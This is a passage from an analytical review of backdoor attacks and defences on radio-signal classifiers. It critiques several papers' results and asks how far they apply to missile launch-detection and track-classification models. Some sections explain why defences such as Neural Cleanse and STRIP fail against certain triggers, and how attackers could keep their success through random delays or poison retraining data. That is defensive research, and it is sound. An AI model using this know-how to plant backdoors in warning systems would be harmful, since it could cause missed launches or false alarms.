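Neural Cleanse examines a finished model and tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class t, the defender searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign every input to t:

$$\min_{m,\delta}\ \sum_{x}L\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The pattern δ holds new values, and the mask m sets how far each number in the input moves towards them. The weight λ sets how strongly large masks are penalised. Making a clean model assign inputs to a chosen class usually takes a large change, but in a backdoored model the search may find the trigger, which is a much smaller change.

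The defender then calculates an anomaly index for each class by taking the distance between its mask size and the median mask size, and dividing it by 1.4826 times the median of these distances. A class is suspicious if its mask is unusually small and its index is above 2. For example, if the median size is 90 and the median distance is 5, a class with a mask size of 40 has an index of about 6.7. The comparison needs several classes because, with only two, both sizes are equally far from the median and both indices are always 0.67, even if the model has a backdoor.

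STRIP examines inputs while the model is in use. The defender mixes a suspect input with N different clean samples and calculates the average entropy of the model's answers:

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c}p_{n,c}\log p_{n,c}$$

Here p_{n,c} is the probability that the model gives to class c for mixture n. Mixing should make the model's prediction for a clean input less certain, which raises the entropy. If the input carries a trigger, the model should still give the target class a high probability, so the entropy stays low. The method works only if the trigger survives the mixing. A rotation trigger probably would not, because the sum of a rotated signal and an unrotated one has no single rotation.

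Activation clustering looks for poisoned samples in the training data. The defender trains a model on the data and records the activity of its last hidden layer for each sample labelled as a given class. The defender then compresses these records to a few dimensions and splits them into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that groups points by distance. Poisoned samples should form their own group, because the model classifies them by the trigger.

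How well this works depends on the share p of the class that is poisoned. Suppose the poisoned group lies at a distance d from the clean one, and the records have a standard deviation s along their widest direction. Separating the poisoned group reduces the average squared distance within groups by p(1 − p)d², while splitting the whole class in half reduces it by about 0.64s². K-means tends towards the split with the larger reduction. With 40% of the class poisoned, it finds the poisoned group if d is more than about 1.6s. With 1% poisoned, d has to be more than about 8s.

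Fine-pruning is meant to remove the backdoor without finding the trigger. The defender runs clean samples through the model, deletes the units that respond least, and retrains the remaining network on clean samples. The method relies on the trigger activating separate units that stay inactive on clean data. If the trigger resembles real features of the target class, the same units may respond to both, and pruning them to remove the backdoor would also damage the model's ability to recognise that class.

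### Neural Cleanse and STRIP on radio signals

Salmi and Bogucka tested their amplifier trigger against three of these defences. They report that all eleven modulations had anomaly indices between 0.92 and 1.13, well below the threshold of 2. The standard formula cannot produce these values, because with eleven classes the median class has an index of exactly 0 and at least six classes have an index of 0.67 or less. The numbers may be each class's mask size divided by the median. If so, no class needed a much smaller change than the others, and the conclusion would still hold.

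The paper attributes Neural Cleanse's failure to the inability of an additive pattern to approximate amplifier distortion. But in the paper's own equations, the attack is additive. The attacker has one pattern for each poisoned symbol and adds one of them, chosen at random, to the test signal. With 5% of 10,000 symbols poisoned, that makes 500 patterns. Neural Cleanse searches for a single pattern that works on every input, so the number of different patterns is a more likely reason it fails.

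STRIP also barely distinguished triggered symbols from clean ones. Mean entropy was 1.81 for triggered symbols and 1.83 for clean ones, and detection confidence was below 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Zhao and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and STRIP on their jointly optimised trigger. Neural Cleanse's anomaly index stayed below 2 for all three placements, in both modulation classification and RF fingerprinting. They show one STRIP result, from modulation classification, in which the entropies of clean and triggered signals overlapped between 0 and 0.4. The maximum entropy for 24 classes is above 3, so the classifier stayed confident even when clean signals were mixed. STRIP relies on mixing to make the classifier uncertain about clean signals, so the overlap reflects a poor match between STRIP and this classifier more than the trigger's stealth.

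A defence's failure is easier to interpret if we know whether the same implementation can detect any backdoors. Salmi and Bogucka check this in their SHAP paper by running three defences on three triggers.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse index | STRIP entropy gap | STRIP detection | Detection by activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-location noise | 1.1 | 0.05 | 60% | 29.3% |
| Random vectors | 2.6 | 0.8 | 95% | 72.2% |
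| Placed using SHAP | 0.92 to 1.13 | 0.02 | 54% | 8.15% |

All three defences detected the random vectors, a fixed pattern added to recorded signals, which is the kind of trigger Neural Cleanse and STRIP are designed to find. The SHAP-placed trigger passes through a simulated channel that changes it from one symbol to the next, so its advantage may come partly from being inserted before the channel.

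The last row has the same Neural Cleanse range, entropy gap and STRIP percentage as the amplifier paper, although the trigger, symbol length and channel differ. Three exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so the two papers are not independent tests of these defences.

STRIP, which flags inputs with unusually low entropy, hardly worked on any of the four triggers that Tianya Zhao and colleagues tested in RF fingerprinting, across five datasets and two signal formats. Even the crude *BadNets*-style trigger lowered average entropy in only two of ten tests, by less than 0.01. The LIME-guided trigger raised it in all ten, including by 0.30 on spectrograms from the CORES dataset. A detector that also flagged unusually high entropy might have detected the trigger in that case, depending on how much entropy varies between clean signals.

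Isolation forest makes random cuts through the data and flags points that take few cuts to separate from the rest. On ORACLE, it flagged 17% of the I/Q signals with the LIME-guided trigger and 16% of the clean ones. On the LoRa signals, it flagged 48% of those with the trigger and 44% of the clean ones. Converting signals to spectrograms made some of the cruder triggers easier to detect. On CORES, the share of signals with the Gaussian noise trigger that were flagged rose from 6% to 53%.

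### Looking for two groups in the training data

Activation clustering has the best record against radio triggers, and two of the research teams that used it successfully were testing their own attacks. *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers* reports that, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 18 decibels, the 250 signals labelled BPSK, 100 of which were poisoned, formed two clusters, while the 150 labelled 8PSK formed one. Detection improved with longer triggers and depended little on the noise level. Since the attack needs a trigger of more than about 25 samples, Huang, Liu and Wang conclude that clustering can detect it reliably.

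The test was easy because 40% of the target class was poisoned and each training set had a single noise level. In a training set with mixed noise levels, strong and weak signals of the same modulation could differ more than poisoned and clean ones, and k-means might separate them by strength instead. The paper also does not report how often the method raises a false alarm on clean data.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu report that clustering also finds their rotation trigger when only a few samples are poisoned. The calculation above then implies that the rotated signals lie far from the clean ones inside the network. They compared clustering with a simpler test that flags activations far from the median, using 48 and 480 poisoned signals at 10 decibels. The simpler test was ineffective when few signals were poisoned.

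Clustering did badly against the SHAP-placed trigger, finding only about 8%, and against the amplifier trigger, where the silhouette score was about 0.07. This score measures how well separated two groups are, with a maximum of 1, and Salmi and Bogucka expected more than 0.4 for a successful detection. But the amplifier test used a different procedure, clustering clean and triggered test symbols instead of training samples that share a label. If the attack works, a triggered symbol has to look like the target class in the last layer, since the model's answer depends on that layer. The clean symbols come from eleven modulations and probably differ more from one another than from the triggered ones. The low score therefore doesn't show whether clustering would find the poisoned symbols in the training data.

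A defender also has to decide which of the two groups to discard. Relabelling can make poisoned samples the majority, so the assumption defenders often make, that the smaller group is poisoned, can be wrong. If 10% of WiSig were relabelled as one device, more than nine in ten signals under that device's label would be mislabelled, and discarding the smaller group would remove the genuine ones.

### Pruning and retraining

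For fingerprinting, Tianya Zhao and colleagues deleted half the model's units and then retrained it, first at the original learning rate (the size of each training step) and then at five times that rate. The defender had clean, labelled data equal to 30% of the training set. The table averages their results over four networks and four Wi-Fi datasets, including the merged one.

| Treatment | Success of the LIME-guided trigger | Success of the crude trigger |
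|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| Pruning | 93% | 90% |
| Pruning, then retraining at the original rate | 92% | 84% |
| Pruning, then retraining at five times the rate | 36% | 10% |

One setting made most of the difference. In the fourth row, fine-pruning repaired the model substantially but not completely, whereas an experimenter who stopped at the third row would report that it fails. Individual results in the fourth row ranged from 8% to 71% for the LIME-guided trigger.

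The paper does not report the repaired models' accuracy on clean signals. Larger training steps can also make a model worse at its intended task, so the repair might have reduced this accuracy too much. A defender with this much trusted data could instead train a new classifier on that data alone. It would have no backdoor, and its accuracy would be the natural standard for judging any repair, but the paper does not report that comparison.

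### Random rotations

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the data so that the model learns to ignore the alteration. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu tried it with random rotations to defend against their own rotation trigger. They judged the defence a failure because accuracy on clean signals dropped significantly.

The false labels may have caused much of that drop. If the random rotations cover the full circle, they hide the trigger, as an unknown phase in transmission would, so the backdoor cannot work. The poisoned QAM16 signals then look like ordinary QAM16 signals labelled 8PSK. In the clean-accuracy test, 400 of the 800 QAM16 training signals at each noise level were poisoned, so half of that class would have the wrong label and no classifier could learn it properly. With 100 poisoned signals, an eighth of the labels would be wrong and the damage should be much smaller.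 If this explanation is right, augmentation turns a hidden backdoor into ordinary availability poisoning, which accuracy checks can catch.

### Training safely on poisoned data

The group that designed TSBA, the attack that fits a trigger to each time series, later published a defence. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*, rely on the observation that a model usually learns a trigger faster than its intended task. An earlier method, anti-backdoor learning (ABL), isolates the samples with the lowest loss early in training and later makes the model unlearn them. The new method, E2ABL, does everything in one training run:

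1. It adds a second, temporary output to the early layers of the network. These layers can learn a simple trigger but not much of the real task.
2. After a short warm-up, it ranks the training samples by how quickly their loss falls. The first drop counts fully, the next a quarter, the next a ninth, and so on.
3. The fastest 20% train only the temporary output, and the rest train the main one.
4. The fastest 1% are the most suspicious. The main output suggests new labels for them, and they rejoin its training with those labels.

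The defender repeats the ranking after every pass through the data and removes the temporary output at the end. The defender needs no clean samples and does not have to know whether an attack took place.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on three time-series datasets, with 10% of the training data poisoned. The table gives the results against a version of TSBA, with clean accuracy in brackets.

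| Dataset | No defence | Fine-pruning | ABL | E2ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicDigits (speech) | 97.7% (83.5%) | 63.2% (62.2%) | 24.1% (79.2%) | 16.9% (81.5%) |
| ECG5000 (heartbeats) | 98.7% (98.1%) | 58.7% (63.5%) | 10.8% (91.7%) | 8.6% (94.8%) |
| UWave (gestures) | 94.1% (89.7%) | 54.7% (73.7%) | 15.3% (84.8%) | 14.6% (89.3%) |

Against two other time-series attacks, E2ABL cut the success rate to below 3%. When the data was not poisoned, it had almost no effect on accuracy, which was 92.5% on UWave with or without it. A 14.6% success rate is still about ten times what ordinary errors would produce on UWave, which has eight classes. In tests on photographs, the attack succeeded noticeably more often when even fewer than five poisoned samples remained in the trusted part of the data.

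The method also assumes that the attacker poisoned less than 20% of the training set and that the trigger is easier to learn than the task. These assumptions may not hold for radio data. At high signal-to-noise ratios, some modulations are very easy to tell apart, so clean signals could fill the suspicious 20%, while a weak trigger in noisy signals might be slow to learn. *TimeGuard* criticises E2ABL for ignoring the order of values in time and describes defences for time series as largely unexplored. For forecasting, Obioma and colleagues keep suspicious training data and correct its target values.

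### Training with trigger-like waveforms

A more recent defence is specific to radio. *Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) simulates two transmitters that send compressed descriptions of photographs over a shared channel. Neural networks at the receiver rebuild and classify the photographs. During training, the attacker transmits a weak, fixed random waveform and pairs it with a false label for one transmitter's photographs. The attacker later sends the same waveform to trigger the backdoor.

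The defender also adds waveforms to the received signals during training, but keeps the correct labels. With this defence, the attack's success rate fell to about 10%, the level expected by chance with ten classes, at every trigger strength and poisoning rate tested. Average classification accuracy was slightly higher than without any attack.

The result depends on which waveform the defender uses. Sagduyu and colleagues write that the defender does not know the attacker's waveform and generates others independently. But they use the same symbol for the waveform in their attack and defence equations, and describe the injection process as the same. If the two waveforms were identical, the defender's correct labels would directly contradict the attacker's false ones, and the defence's success would be unsurprising. Two independent random waveforms of 100 complex samples typically have a correlation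 of only 0.1, so a network could learn to ignore the defender's and still respond to the attacker's. Protection against an unknown trigger would therefore be a much stronger result. The same doubt applies to NADAFD, the defence for shared SAR training.

In the simulation, the attack's success rate fell almost to chance when the trigger arrived with a different delay from the one used in training. Legitimate transmitters could therefore defend against the attack by varying their timing, but the attacker can prepare for this by training with random delays. Doing so over a range of ten samples preserved 91.5% of the original success rate.

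### What the defender has to hold

| Defence | Poisoned training data | Access to the model | Clean samples | Triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | No | Weights | Yes | No |
| STRIP | No | Outputs only | Yes | Yes |
| Activation clustering | Yes | Last hidden layer | No | No |
| Fine-pruning | No | Weights | Yes, labelled | No |
| Random rotations | Yes | Control of training | No | No |
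| E2ABL | Yes | Control of training | No | No |
| Trigger-like waveforms | Yes | Control of training | Yes, labelled | No, but a good guess may help |

Someone who downloads a trained model has no training data to cluster, so they have to rely on Neural Cleanse, STRIP or fine-pruning. Clustering doesn't help with outsourced training either. In the attack by Zhao and colleagues, the contractor adds the triggers and false labels, so the customer's own copy of the data is clean. That copy would be ideal for fine-pruning, but Zhao and colleagues tested only Neural Cleanse and STRIP. When the attacker only contributes data, the victim can use clustering or E2ABL before deploying the model. STRIP can work after deployment, but the receiver has to run the model many times for every signal.

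### Checks based on the signal itself

Few of these tests use what engineers know about the signals. Huang, Liu and Wang say higher-order statistics are particularly effective against the rotation attack, but they base this on earlier work on modulation classification and do not test them on poisoned data.

Another simple check is to average the signals in each class. For most modulations, the data and phase vary enough between recordings that the I/Q values at each position largely cancel out, but a fixed trigger remains. Suppose someone contributed signals like those of Zhao and colleagues to a shared dataset, with 10% of the training set poisoned. The target class would hold about 11,000 signals, about 70% of them carrying the trigger. Ordinary signals would average out to about 1% of their typical amplitude. The trigger moves each altered sample by about a third of that amplitude, so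 it would leave an average of nearly a quarter. The check would fail if the trigger passed through a channel with random phase, unless the defender first rotated all the signals to a common phase.

A defender could also modify Neural Cleanse to search for the smallest rotation that sends every signal to one class, instead of a mask and a pattern. The search would then have only one variable, the angle. This would suit the 2019 rotation trigger but not a trigger that attackers add at a few positions.

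Each of these checks detects only some attacks. For example, a check of higher-order statistics would miss the hidden trigger, which activation clustering found. None of these papers runs both checks on the same training set.

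## What do launch-detection and track-classification models learn from?

How far the backdoor results apply to missile warning depends partly on what its models take as input and where their training data comes from. These models have two main tasks. Launch detection means deciding from sensor data, usually infrared, whether someone has launched a missile. Track classification means deciding what kind of object produced a series of measurements, such as a warhead, a decoy or a piece of debris.

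The tasks mostly take place in different parts of a flight. *An Overview of Sensors for Long Range Missile Defense* (Fontana and Di Lauro, 2022) divides a ballistic missile's flight into three phases. Launch detection has to work during the boost phase, when the engines burn and give off a great deal of heat. This phase lasts 70 seconds for a short-range Scud-B, about three minutes for an American Minuteman III and five for an SS-18, a very large intercontinental missile. An intercontinental missile then coasts through space for about 20 minutes. Telling warheads from decoys is mainly a task for this midcourse phase. The missile re-enters the atmosphere for the last two minutes.

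### A bright point that moves

A rocket's exhaust plume is hot, but from orbit it is a small, dim target. *Investigating Detectability of Infrared Radiation Based on Image Evaluation for Engine Flame* explains that the atmosphere strongly absorbs some of the plume's radiation and that the Earth's own radiation interferes with the rest. If each pixel of a satellite's sensor covers 30 microradians, then from geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, it covers a square about a kilometre wide on the ground, and a plume 100 metres across fills roughly 1% of it.

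The image therefore contains almost no information about shape, so a model has to use changes in the bright point's brightness and position from frame to frame. A plume should brighten as it climbs above the air that absorbs its radiation, and fade when a stage burns out. A large fire can also be bright, but it stays in place.

Launch-detection and track-classification models need many labelled recordings for training. Collecting large volumes of data with precisely known contents from real sensors is impractical, so the Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT) developed a simulator called ASSET. It generates infrared and visible-light sensor data with realistic noise and sensor faults, and the user knows exactly what is in every frame. However, a network trained on this data learns the simulator's version of clouds, terrain and noise.

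Data on real launches is easier to collect with a different sensor, the smartphone microphone. *Rocket Launch Detection with Smartphone Audio and Transfer Learning* describes a detector that uses audio from smartphones 10 to 70 kilometres from the launch site. It was trained and tested on recordings of launches, explosions and other sounds, and was 97% accurate, with a false positive rate below 1%.

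A 1% false-alarm rate would be poor for a warning system. A detector making one decision a minute would raise about 14 false alarms a day, and because launches are so rare, nearly all its alarms would be false. Demonstrating a much lower rate is also hard. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million independent launch-free examples without a single false alarm.

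### Height and speed

Some track classifiers use only altitude and speed. In *Machine Learning for Launch Assessment* (2021), Dichter built one from 122 real launches. The altitude and speed were copied from three rocket makers' public webcasts, once a second for the first ten minutes of each launch. The classifier identifies the rocket's maker and its destination (suborbital, low Earth orbit or beyond).

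The classifier has no trained weights. It compares the observed sequence X with each recorded launch Y by dynamic time warping, which pairs up points from the two sequences in order and may match one point with several. With P pairs, where pair p matches x at time n_p with y at time m_p, the distance is

$$\mathrm{DTW}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\lVert x_{n_p}-y_{m_p}\rVert^{2}$$

for the pairing with the lowest total cost. If one rocket takes 20 seconds over a change of course that another completes in 15, the method can still match them. The three most similar launches then vote, and votes from rare classes count for more.

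With up to 30 seconds of observations, the classifier was right about 88% of the time on both questions. It recognised 98% of suborbital launches from a single observation and all of them after 20 seconds. Of the flights in the collection, these are the most like a ballistic missile's, but there are only nine. Dichter ran 100,000 tests, but on randomly chosen segments of the same flights. One maker accounts for 100 of the 122 launches. Dichter attributes most of the errors to the sparse data, since a launch on an unusual path has no close neighbour in the library. The classifier would always misidentify the maker of a rocket from a fourth maker, because its three votes can only go to makers already in the library.

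The webcast figures are also tidier than a radar track is likely to be. *Space Target Classification Improvement by Generating Micro-Doppler Signatures Considering Incident Angle* puts the number of radar measurements in the boost phase at just 10 to 20. Eckert (2020), in *On the Classification of Intermediate Range Missiles During Launch*, tried to account for radar errors by adding noise to simulated missile flights and passing them through an α-β filter, one of the simplest tracking filters. The filter predicts the next position x⁻ and speed v⁻, compares the prediction with the measured position z, and corrects both:

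$$x=x^{-}+\alpha\,(z-x^{-}),\qquad v=v^{-}+\frac{\beta}{T}\,(z-x^{-})$$

T is the time between measurements. If the filter predicts a height of 10,000 metres, the radar measures 10,100, α is 0.5, β is 0.1 and T is one second, the new estimate is 10,050 metres and the estimated climb rate rises by 10 metres per second. Small values of α and β smooth out noise but make the estimate lag behind an accelerating rocket. A classifier trained on filtered tracks learns from these errors as well as from the missile's motion.

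Eckert's best classifier, a support vector machine (which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between classes), correctly identified every missile in the test set. A perfect score on simulated flights mainly shows that the simulated missile types are easy to separate. Real missiles of one type differ in payload, fuel and chosen path, and a simulator includes only the variation its designers thought of.

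Researchers have applied similar methods to hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre inside the atmosphere. *Machine Learning for Speech Forensics and Hypersonic Vehicle Applications* uses estimates of aerodynamic state to distinguish several gliders and a cone-shaped re-entry vehicle. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) criticises this kind of work because identifying a vehicle does not predict its path, which a defender needs to know.

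### Spin, tumbling and echo strength

Height and speed are much less useful for telling objects apart in midcourse. A warhead, a balloon decoy and a scrap of metal released together stay on nearly the same path because there is no air to slow the lighter objects, but they rotate differently. A warhead usually spins for stability while its axis slowly traces a narrow cone, a motion called precession, whereas debris tumbles end over end.

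A radar can measure this through micro-Doppler. A part moving towards the radar at speed v raises the frequency of its echo by 2v/λ, where λ is the wavelength. For example, a radar might have a wavelength of 3 centimetres and be tracking a warhead whose tip is a metre from its centre of mass. If the warhead's axis leans by 10 degrees and goes round three times a second, the tip moves at about 3.3 metres per second and shifts the echo by up to 220 hertz. The end of a piece of debris of the same size, tumbling at the same rate, moves at 19 metres per second and shifts the echo by up to 1,260 hertz.

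In *Classification of Space Objects by Using Deep Learning with Micro-Doppler Signature Images*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell apart three cone-shaped objects and three shapes of debris. They simulated all their data because echoes from real cones and debris are hard to gather. For each observation time, they made 93,312 spectrograms and as many diagrams showing how often each speed recurs. A network that took both as input was 97.26% accurate with one second of observation and 98.79% accurate with four.

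These results probably overstate how well the network handles unfamiliar motion. Each cone appears in 1,080 motions, which combine 12 rotation rates, 18 viewing angles and five precession angles. Each motion has eight spectrograms, one without noise and seven at different noise levels, for a total of 8,640 per cone. Jung and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the data to training. If they assigned each image separately, as their description suggests, practically every test image had a copy in the training set that differed only in its noise.

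A radar can also record the strength of the whole echo, expressed as an area called the radar cross-section, which rises and falls as the object turns. *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) simulated two radars that record cross-section and three that record range profiles, and classified objects as warheads, heavy decoys, light decoys or debris. With one method of compressing the features, single radars averaged 68% to 88% accuracy across nine learning methods. Combining all five radars raised this to between 92% and 97%, depending on the combining rule. The least accurate radar sent one pulse a second, too few to follow a warhead whose axis goes round one and a half to two times a second.

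The dataset is small, with eight objects, two per class, each with one fixed motion and all on a single trajectory. Wei and colleagues cut 280 seconds of observation into windows that start one second apart, which would give about 2,240 samples. The reported accuracies fit a test set of 448, a fifth of that. The windows last two to ten seconds, so most test windows overlap with training windows. The warheads' axes lean by 5 or 8 degrees and the heavy decoys' by 10 or 12, so the dataset has no warhead that leans by 9. Wei and colleagues call for tests with more tracks and radar positions.

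Infrared sensors can also provide data in midcourse. *Estimating Shape and Micro-Motion Parameter of Rotationally Symmetric Space Objects* notes that at about 100 kilometres even a fairly large object occupies only one pixel, so the input is again a series of brightness values over time.

### The gap between simulated and measured range profiles

None of these midcourse experiments tested its classifier on measured echoes. Studies of ship and aircraft range profiles suggest what could happen in such a test.

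A range profile is very sensitive to the angle of view. For example, two reflectors on an aircraft might be ten metres apart across the line of sight and equally far from a radar with a wavelength of 5.4 centimetres. Their echoes fall in the same cell of the profile and interfere, like the echoes that cause speckle. Turning the aircraft by less than a tenth of a degree is enough to make the echoes cancel. A simulator would need the aircraft's exact shape and attitude to reproduce such details.

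*MFN Decomposition and Related Metrics for High-Resolution Range Profiles Generative Models* (Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab, 2026) uses more than 900,000 measured profiles of 753 ships. Three profiles of one ship, recorded on the same day at almost the same angle, look clearly different. The researchers could label so many profiles because the ships sent AIS messages. Warheads do not send these messages, and few countries can observe another country's warheads from every side.

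*Few-shot Radar High-resolution Range Profile* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much simulation helps when real profiles are scarce. The tests used three aircraft (an An-26, a Cessna Citation and a Yak-42) and a radar with a bandwidth of 400 megahertz, which divides the line of sight into cells of about 37 centimetres. A convolutional network trained on ten measured profiles of each aircraft was 57.3% accurate, where guessing would give 33%. The paper's method added 54,000 simulated profiles of each aircraft and was 90.2% accurate.

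The simulated profiles could not replace the measured ones on their own. The 54.3% result appears to come from training on simulated data alone. If so, 54,000 simulated profiles per aircraft trained the network slightly less well than ten real ones. To combine the two kinds of data, Chen and colleagues first rescale the simulated profiles to match the mean and variance of real profiles from similar angles. They then train the network to produce features that do not reveal whether a profile is simulated, and that are similar for simulated and real profiles of the same aircraft. Five other ways of using the same simulated data reached only 74% to 80%.

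Even one real profile per aircraft was enough to reach 74.9% accuracy. With ten real profiles, more noise lowered accuracy from 90.2% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels to 71.9% at 5 decibels.

The warhead results can't be corrected by subtracting the same number of points, because a smooth cone should be easier to simulate than an aircraft, which has engines, propellers or fans, and control surfaces. But a classifier that scores above 95% on simulated echoes could still be much less accurate on real ones, and the midcourse papers include no measured result that would narrow the range of possible accuracies.

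| Model | Input | Training and test data | Simulated share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rocket Launch Detection with Smartphone Audio and Transfer Learning* | Sound | Recorded launches, explosions and other sounds | None | 97% |
| Dichter | Altitude and speed | 122 space launches | None | About 88% |
| Eckert | Filtered missile tracks | Simulated flights with radar noise | All | 100% |
| Jung and colleagues | Micro-Doppler | 93,312 spectrograms per observation time, plus as many diagrams | All | 97.3% to 98.8% |
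| Wei and colleagues | Cross-section and range profiles | About 2,240 windows from one trajectory | All | 92% to 97%, five radars combined |
| Chen and colleagues | Range profiles | 54,010 training profiles per aircraft | All but ten per aircraft | 90.2%, on measured profiles |

### Machine learning in operational warning

Research on these tasks has military backing. The US Air Force Research Laboratory paid for Dichter's work and helped sponsor ASSET. One of Jung's co-authors works for the radar division of Hanwha Systems, a South Korean arms company, and another works for the country's Agency for Defense Development. This backing doesn't show that a trained model is in service. Jung and colleagues leave a design for actual equipment to future work.

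The best-documented operational system is FORGE, the new American ground system that processes data from missile-warning satellites. It already handles infrared data from the current SBIRS satellites and their predecessors, the first of which was launched in the 1970s, according to Sodders in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, an article by the US Space Force command that buys the system. SciTec (2025), the company that develops FORGE, says the Space Force accepted a second version for operational use on 23 September 2025. That version went to the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado. FORGE is due to support the round-the-clock national warning mission, which belongs to a different squadron, by early 2027.

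The U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery* calls the second version "more automated". Automation need not involve machine learning, since a program that raises an alarm whenever a pixel exceeds a fixed brightness is also automated. Sodders describes FORGE's data processing, satellite control, displays and cybersecurity at some length but doesn't mention artificial intelligence or machine learning.

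Contracts and plans provide little more detail about the algorithms. Space Systems Command's *USSF strengthens Missile Warning Mission with FORGE Enterprise OPIR solution effort award* announces further work on ground processing of infrared data and describes the planned system as scalable and secure. DefenseScoop (2025) reported in March 2025 that the first two next-generation infrared satellites were due to launch in 2026. More satellites will produce more data than the old ground system can process, which is a reason to want machine learning but not evidence that it is used.

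Companies are more forthcoming about AI. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) describes AI that combines data from several sensors and picks out changes that could indicate a threat, to help people make decisions. Its concrete examples, however, are of designing an interceptor faster and predicting a satellite component's failure more than a year ahead. The lack of a warning example could mean that no such model has been fielded, since Lockheed Martin sells these systems and would have good reason to advertise one, but secrecy could explain it equally well.

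There is good evidence of research and commercial interest, but these documents contain no evidence of a trained model that decides whether a launch has taken place, though they do not rule one out. Neither Sodders nor Lockheed Martin explains how the software distinguishes a launch from other hot spots, what data its developers tuned it on, or how often it is wrong. Both discuss only American systems.

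### Rules, people and a second kind of sensor

A classifier in a warning system would work alongside methods that do not learn from examples. Once a ballistic missile's engines stop, gravity alone determines its path until it re-enters the atmosphere, so a program can calculate the impact point from one good estimate of position and velocity. If we ignore air and the Earth's curvature, a missile that leaves the ground at 3 kilometres per second and 45 degrees lands about 920 kilometres away. A 1% error in speed moves the impact point by about 18 kilometres, so the tracking filter must estimate speed accurately.

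The calculation fails if the missile can steer. Dunham (2020) surveyed Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean missiles and found that most can manoeuvre in ways that purely ballistic missiles cannot. American warning and defence still relied on the assumption that most missiles follow parabolic paths to predictable targets. Fixed rules can therefore be out of date in the same way as training data, although the assumptions in a rule are much easier to see.

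People assess the results. The officers Sodders interviewed talk about giving operators better information to interpret, and one recalls that with the older technology "you had to sort through it to get to the truth".

Operators can also compare infrared detections with radar, a practice often called dual phenomenology. Sodders quotes a FORGE manager on matching a hit from SBIRS with information from ground radar. Infrared sensors detect the heat of the plume and radar detects reflected radio waves, so an ordinary cause of error in one is unlikely to affect the other. If infrared sensors raised ten false alarms a year, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of coinciding with a matching false radar track, both would indicate the same false launch about once a century.

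Radar confirmation takes time because a radar cannot detect a missile below its horizon. The Minuteman III's engines stop at a height of about 190 kilometres, where a ground radar can detect the missile only from within about 1,600 kilometres. For an intercontinental launch, the infrared detection may therefore be the only one for several minutes.

The once-a-century figure also holds only if the two kinds of data stay independent until they reach the operator. Sodders reports that FORGE will process all its data centrally and will later take in data from ground-based early-warning radars. The sensors would remain independent, but a fault in the shared software could affect both kinds of data.

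## How well do the published results carry over to launch detection and track classification?

No public study appears to have planted a backdoor in a model that detects launches or classifies missile tracks. Whether the published attacks would work on such a model can only be inferred from experiments on other data. That inference is easier to check one condition at a time. The attacker needs access to the training process, enough altered samples and usually some control over the labels. The trigger then has to get through the sensor and the signal processing and change a decision that may rest on many frames.

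### The closest experiments

The closest published setting is spacecraft telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft sends home about itself. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that the European Space Agency ran in 2025. The organisers trained a forecasting network on 14 years of real telemetry, using three channels averaged over ten-minute intervals. They then made 45 backdoored copies, each with its own trigger, and 217 teams tried to reconstruct the triggers. When a trigger appears in the recent data, the backdoored model predicts that the same shape will soon appear again. Kotowski and colleagues write that, in the worst case, such false forecasts could repeatedly send a spacecraft into safe mode.

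Unlike most backdoor experiments, this one used a network design that the agency is considering for operational use. But the data differs from a missile track in important ways. The channels have a clear, regular cycle and run to more than 736,000 time steps, whereas a boost phase lasts a few minutes. The sensors are also inside a machine whose builders know what normal readings look like.

Launch detection more closely resembles object detection, where a model has to decide whether something is present. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) tests a defence on detectors with three kinds of backdoor, which make the detector misclassify an object, miss it, or report one that isn't there. The last two errors correspond to a missed launch and a false alarm, which Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial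 Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, name as risks of relying more on AI in nuclear warning. The comparison is loose, though, because these detectors look for objects with a visible shape, and a rocket plume seen from geostationary orbit may fill only 1% of a pixel.

### Access, quantity and labels

In every backdoor experiment, the attacker starts with some access to the training process. A success rate of 95% therefore applies only to attackers who already have that access, and doesn't measure how hard it is to get.

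A warning model is probably much harder to access than a gesture recogniser. Bi and colleagues assume that an operator collects recordings from public datasets and individual users because radar data is scarce. A military also has little data but can't use such outside sources as freely. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, which studies evasion attacks on radar images of vehicles, assumes that an attacker generally can't access the victim's model or its measured data.

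Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, writing about data poisoning in general, argues that an attacker does not always have to breach a classified system, because it can be enough to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to take it in. This applies more to models trained on the open internet than to one trained on recordings from a government's own satellites. It still partly applies to the satellite model, since few militaries build every part of a model themselves. Kotowski and colleagues point out that telemetry models need regular retraining as missions and the space environment change, and each round gives attackers another chance to poison the data.

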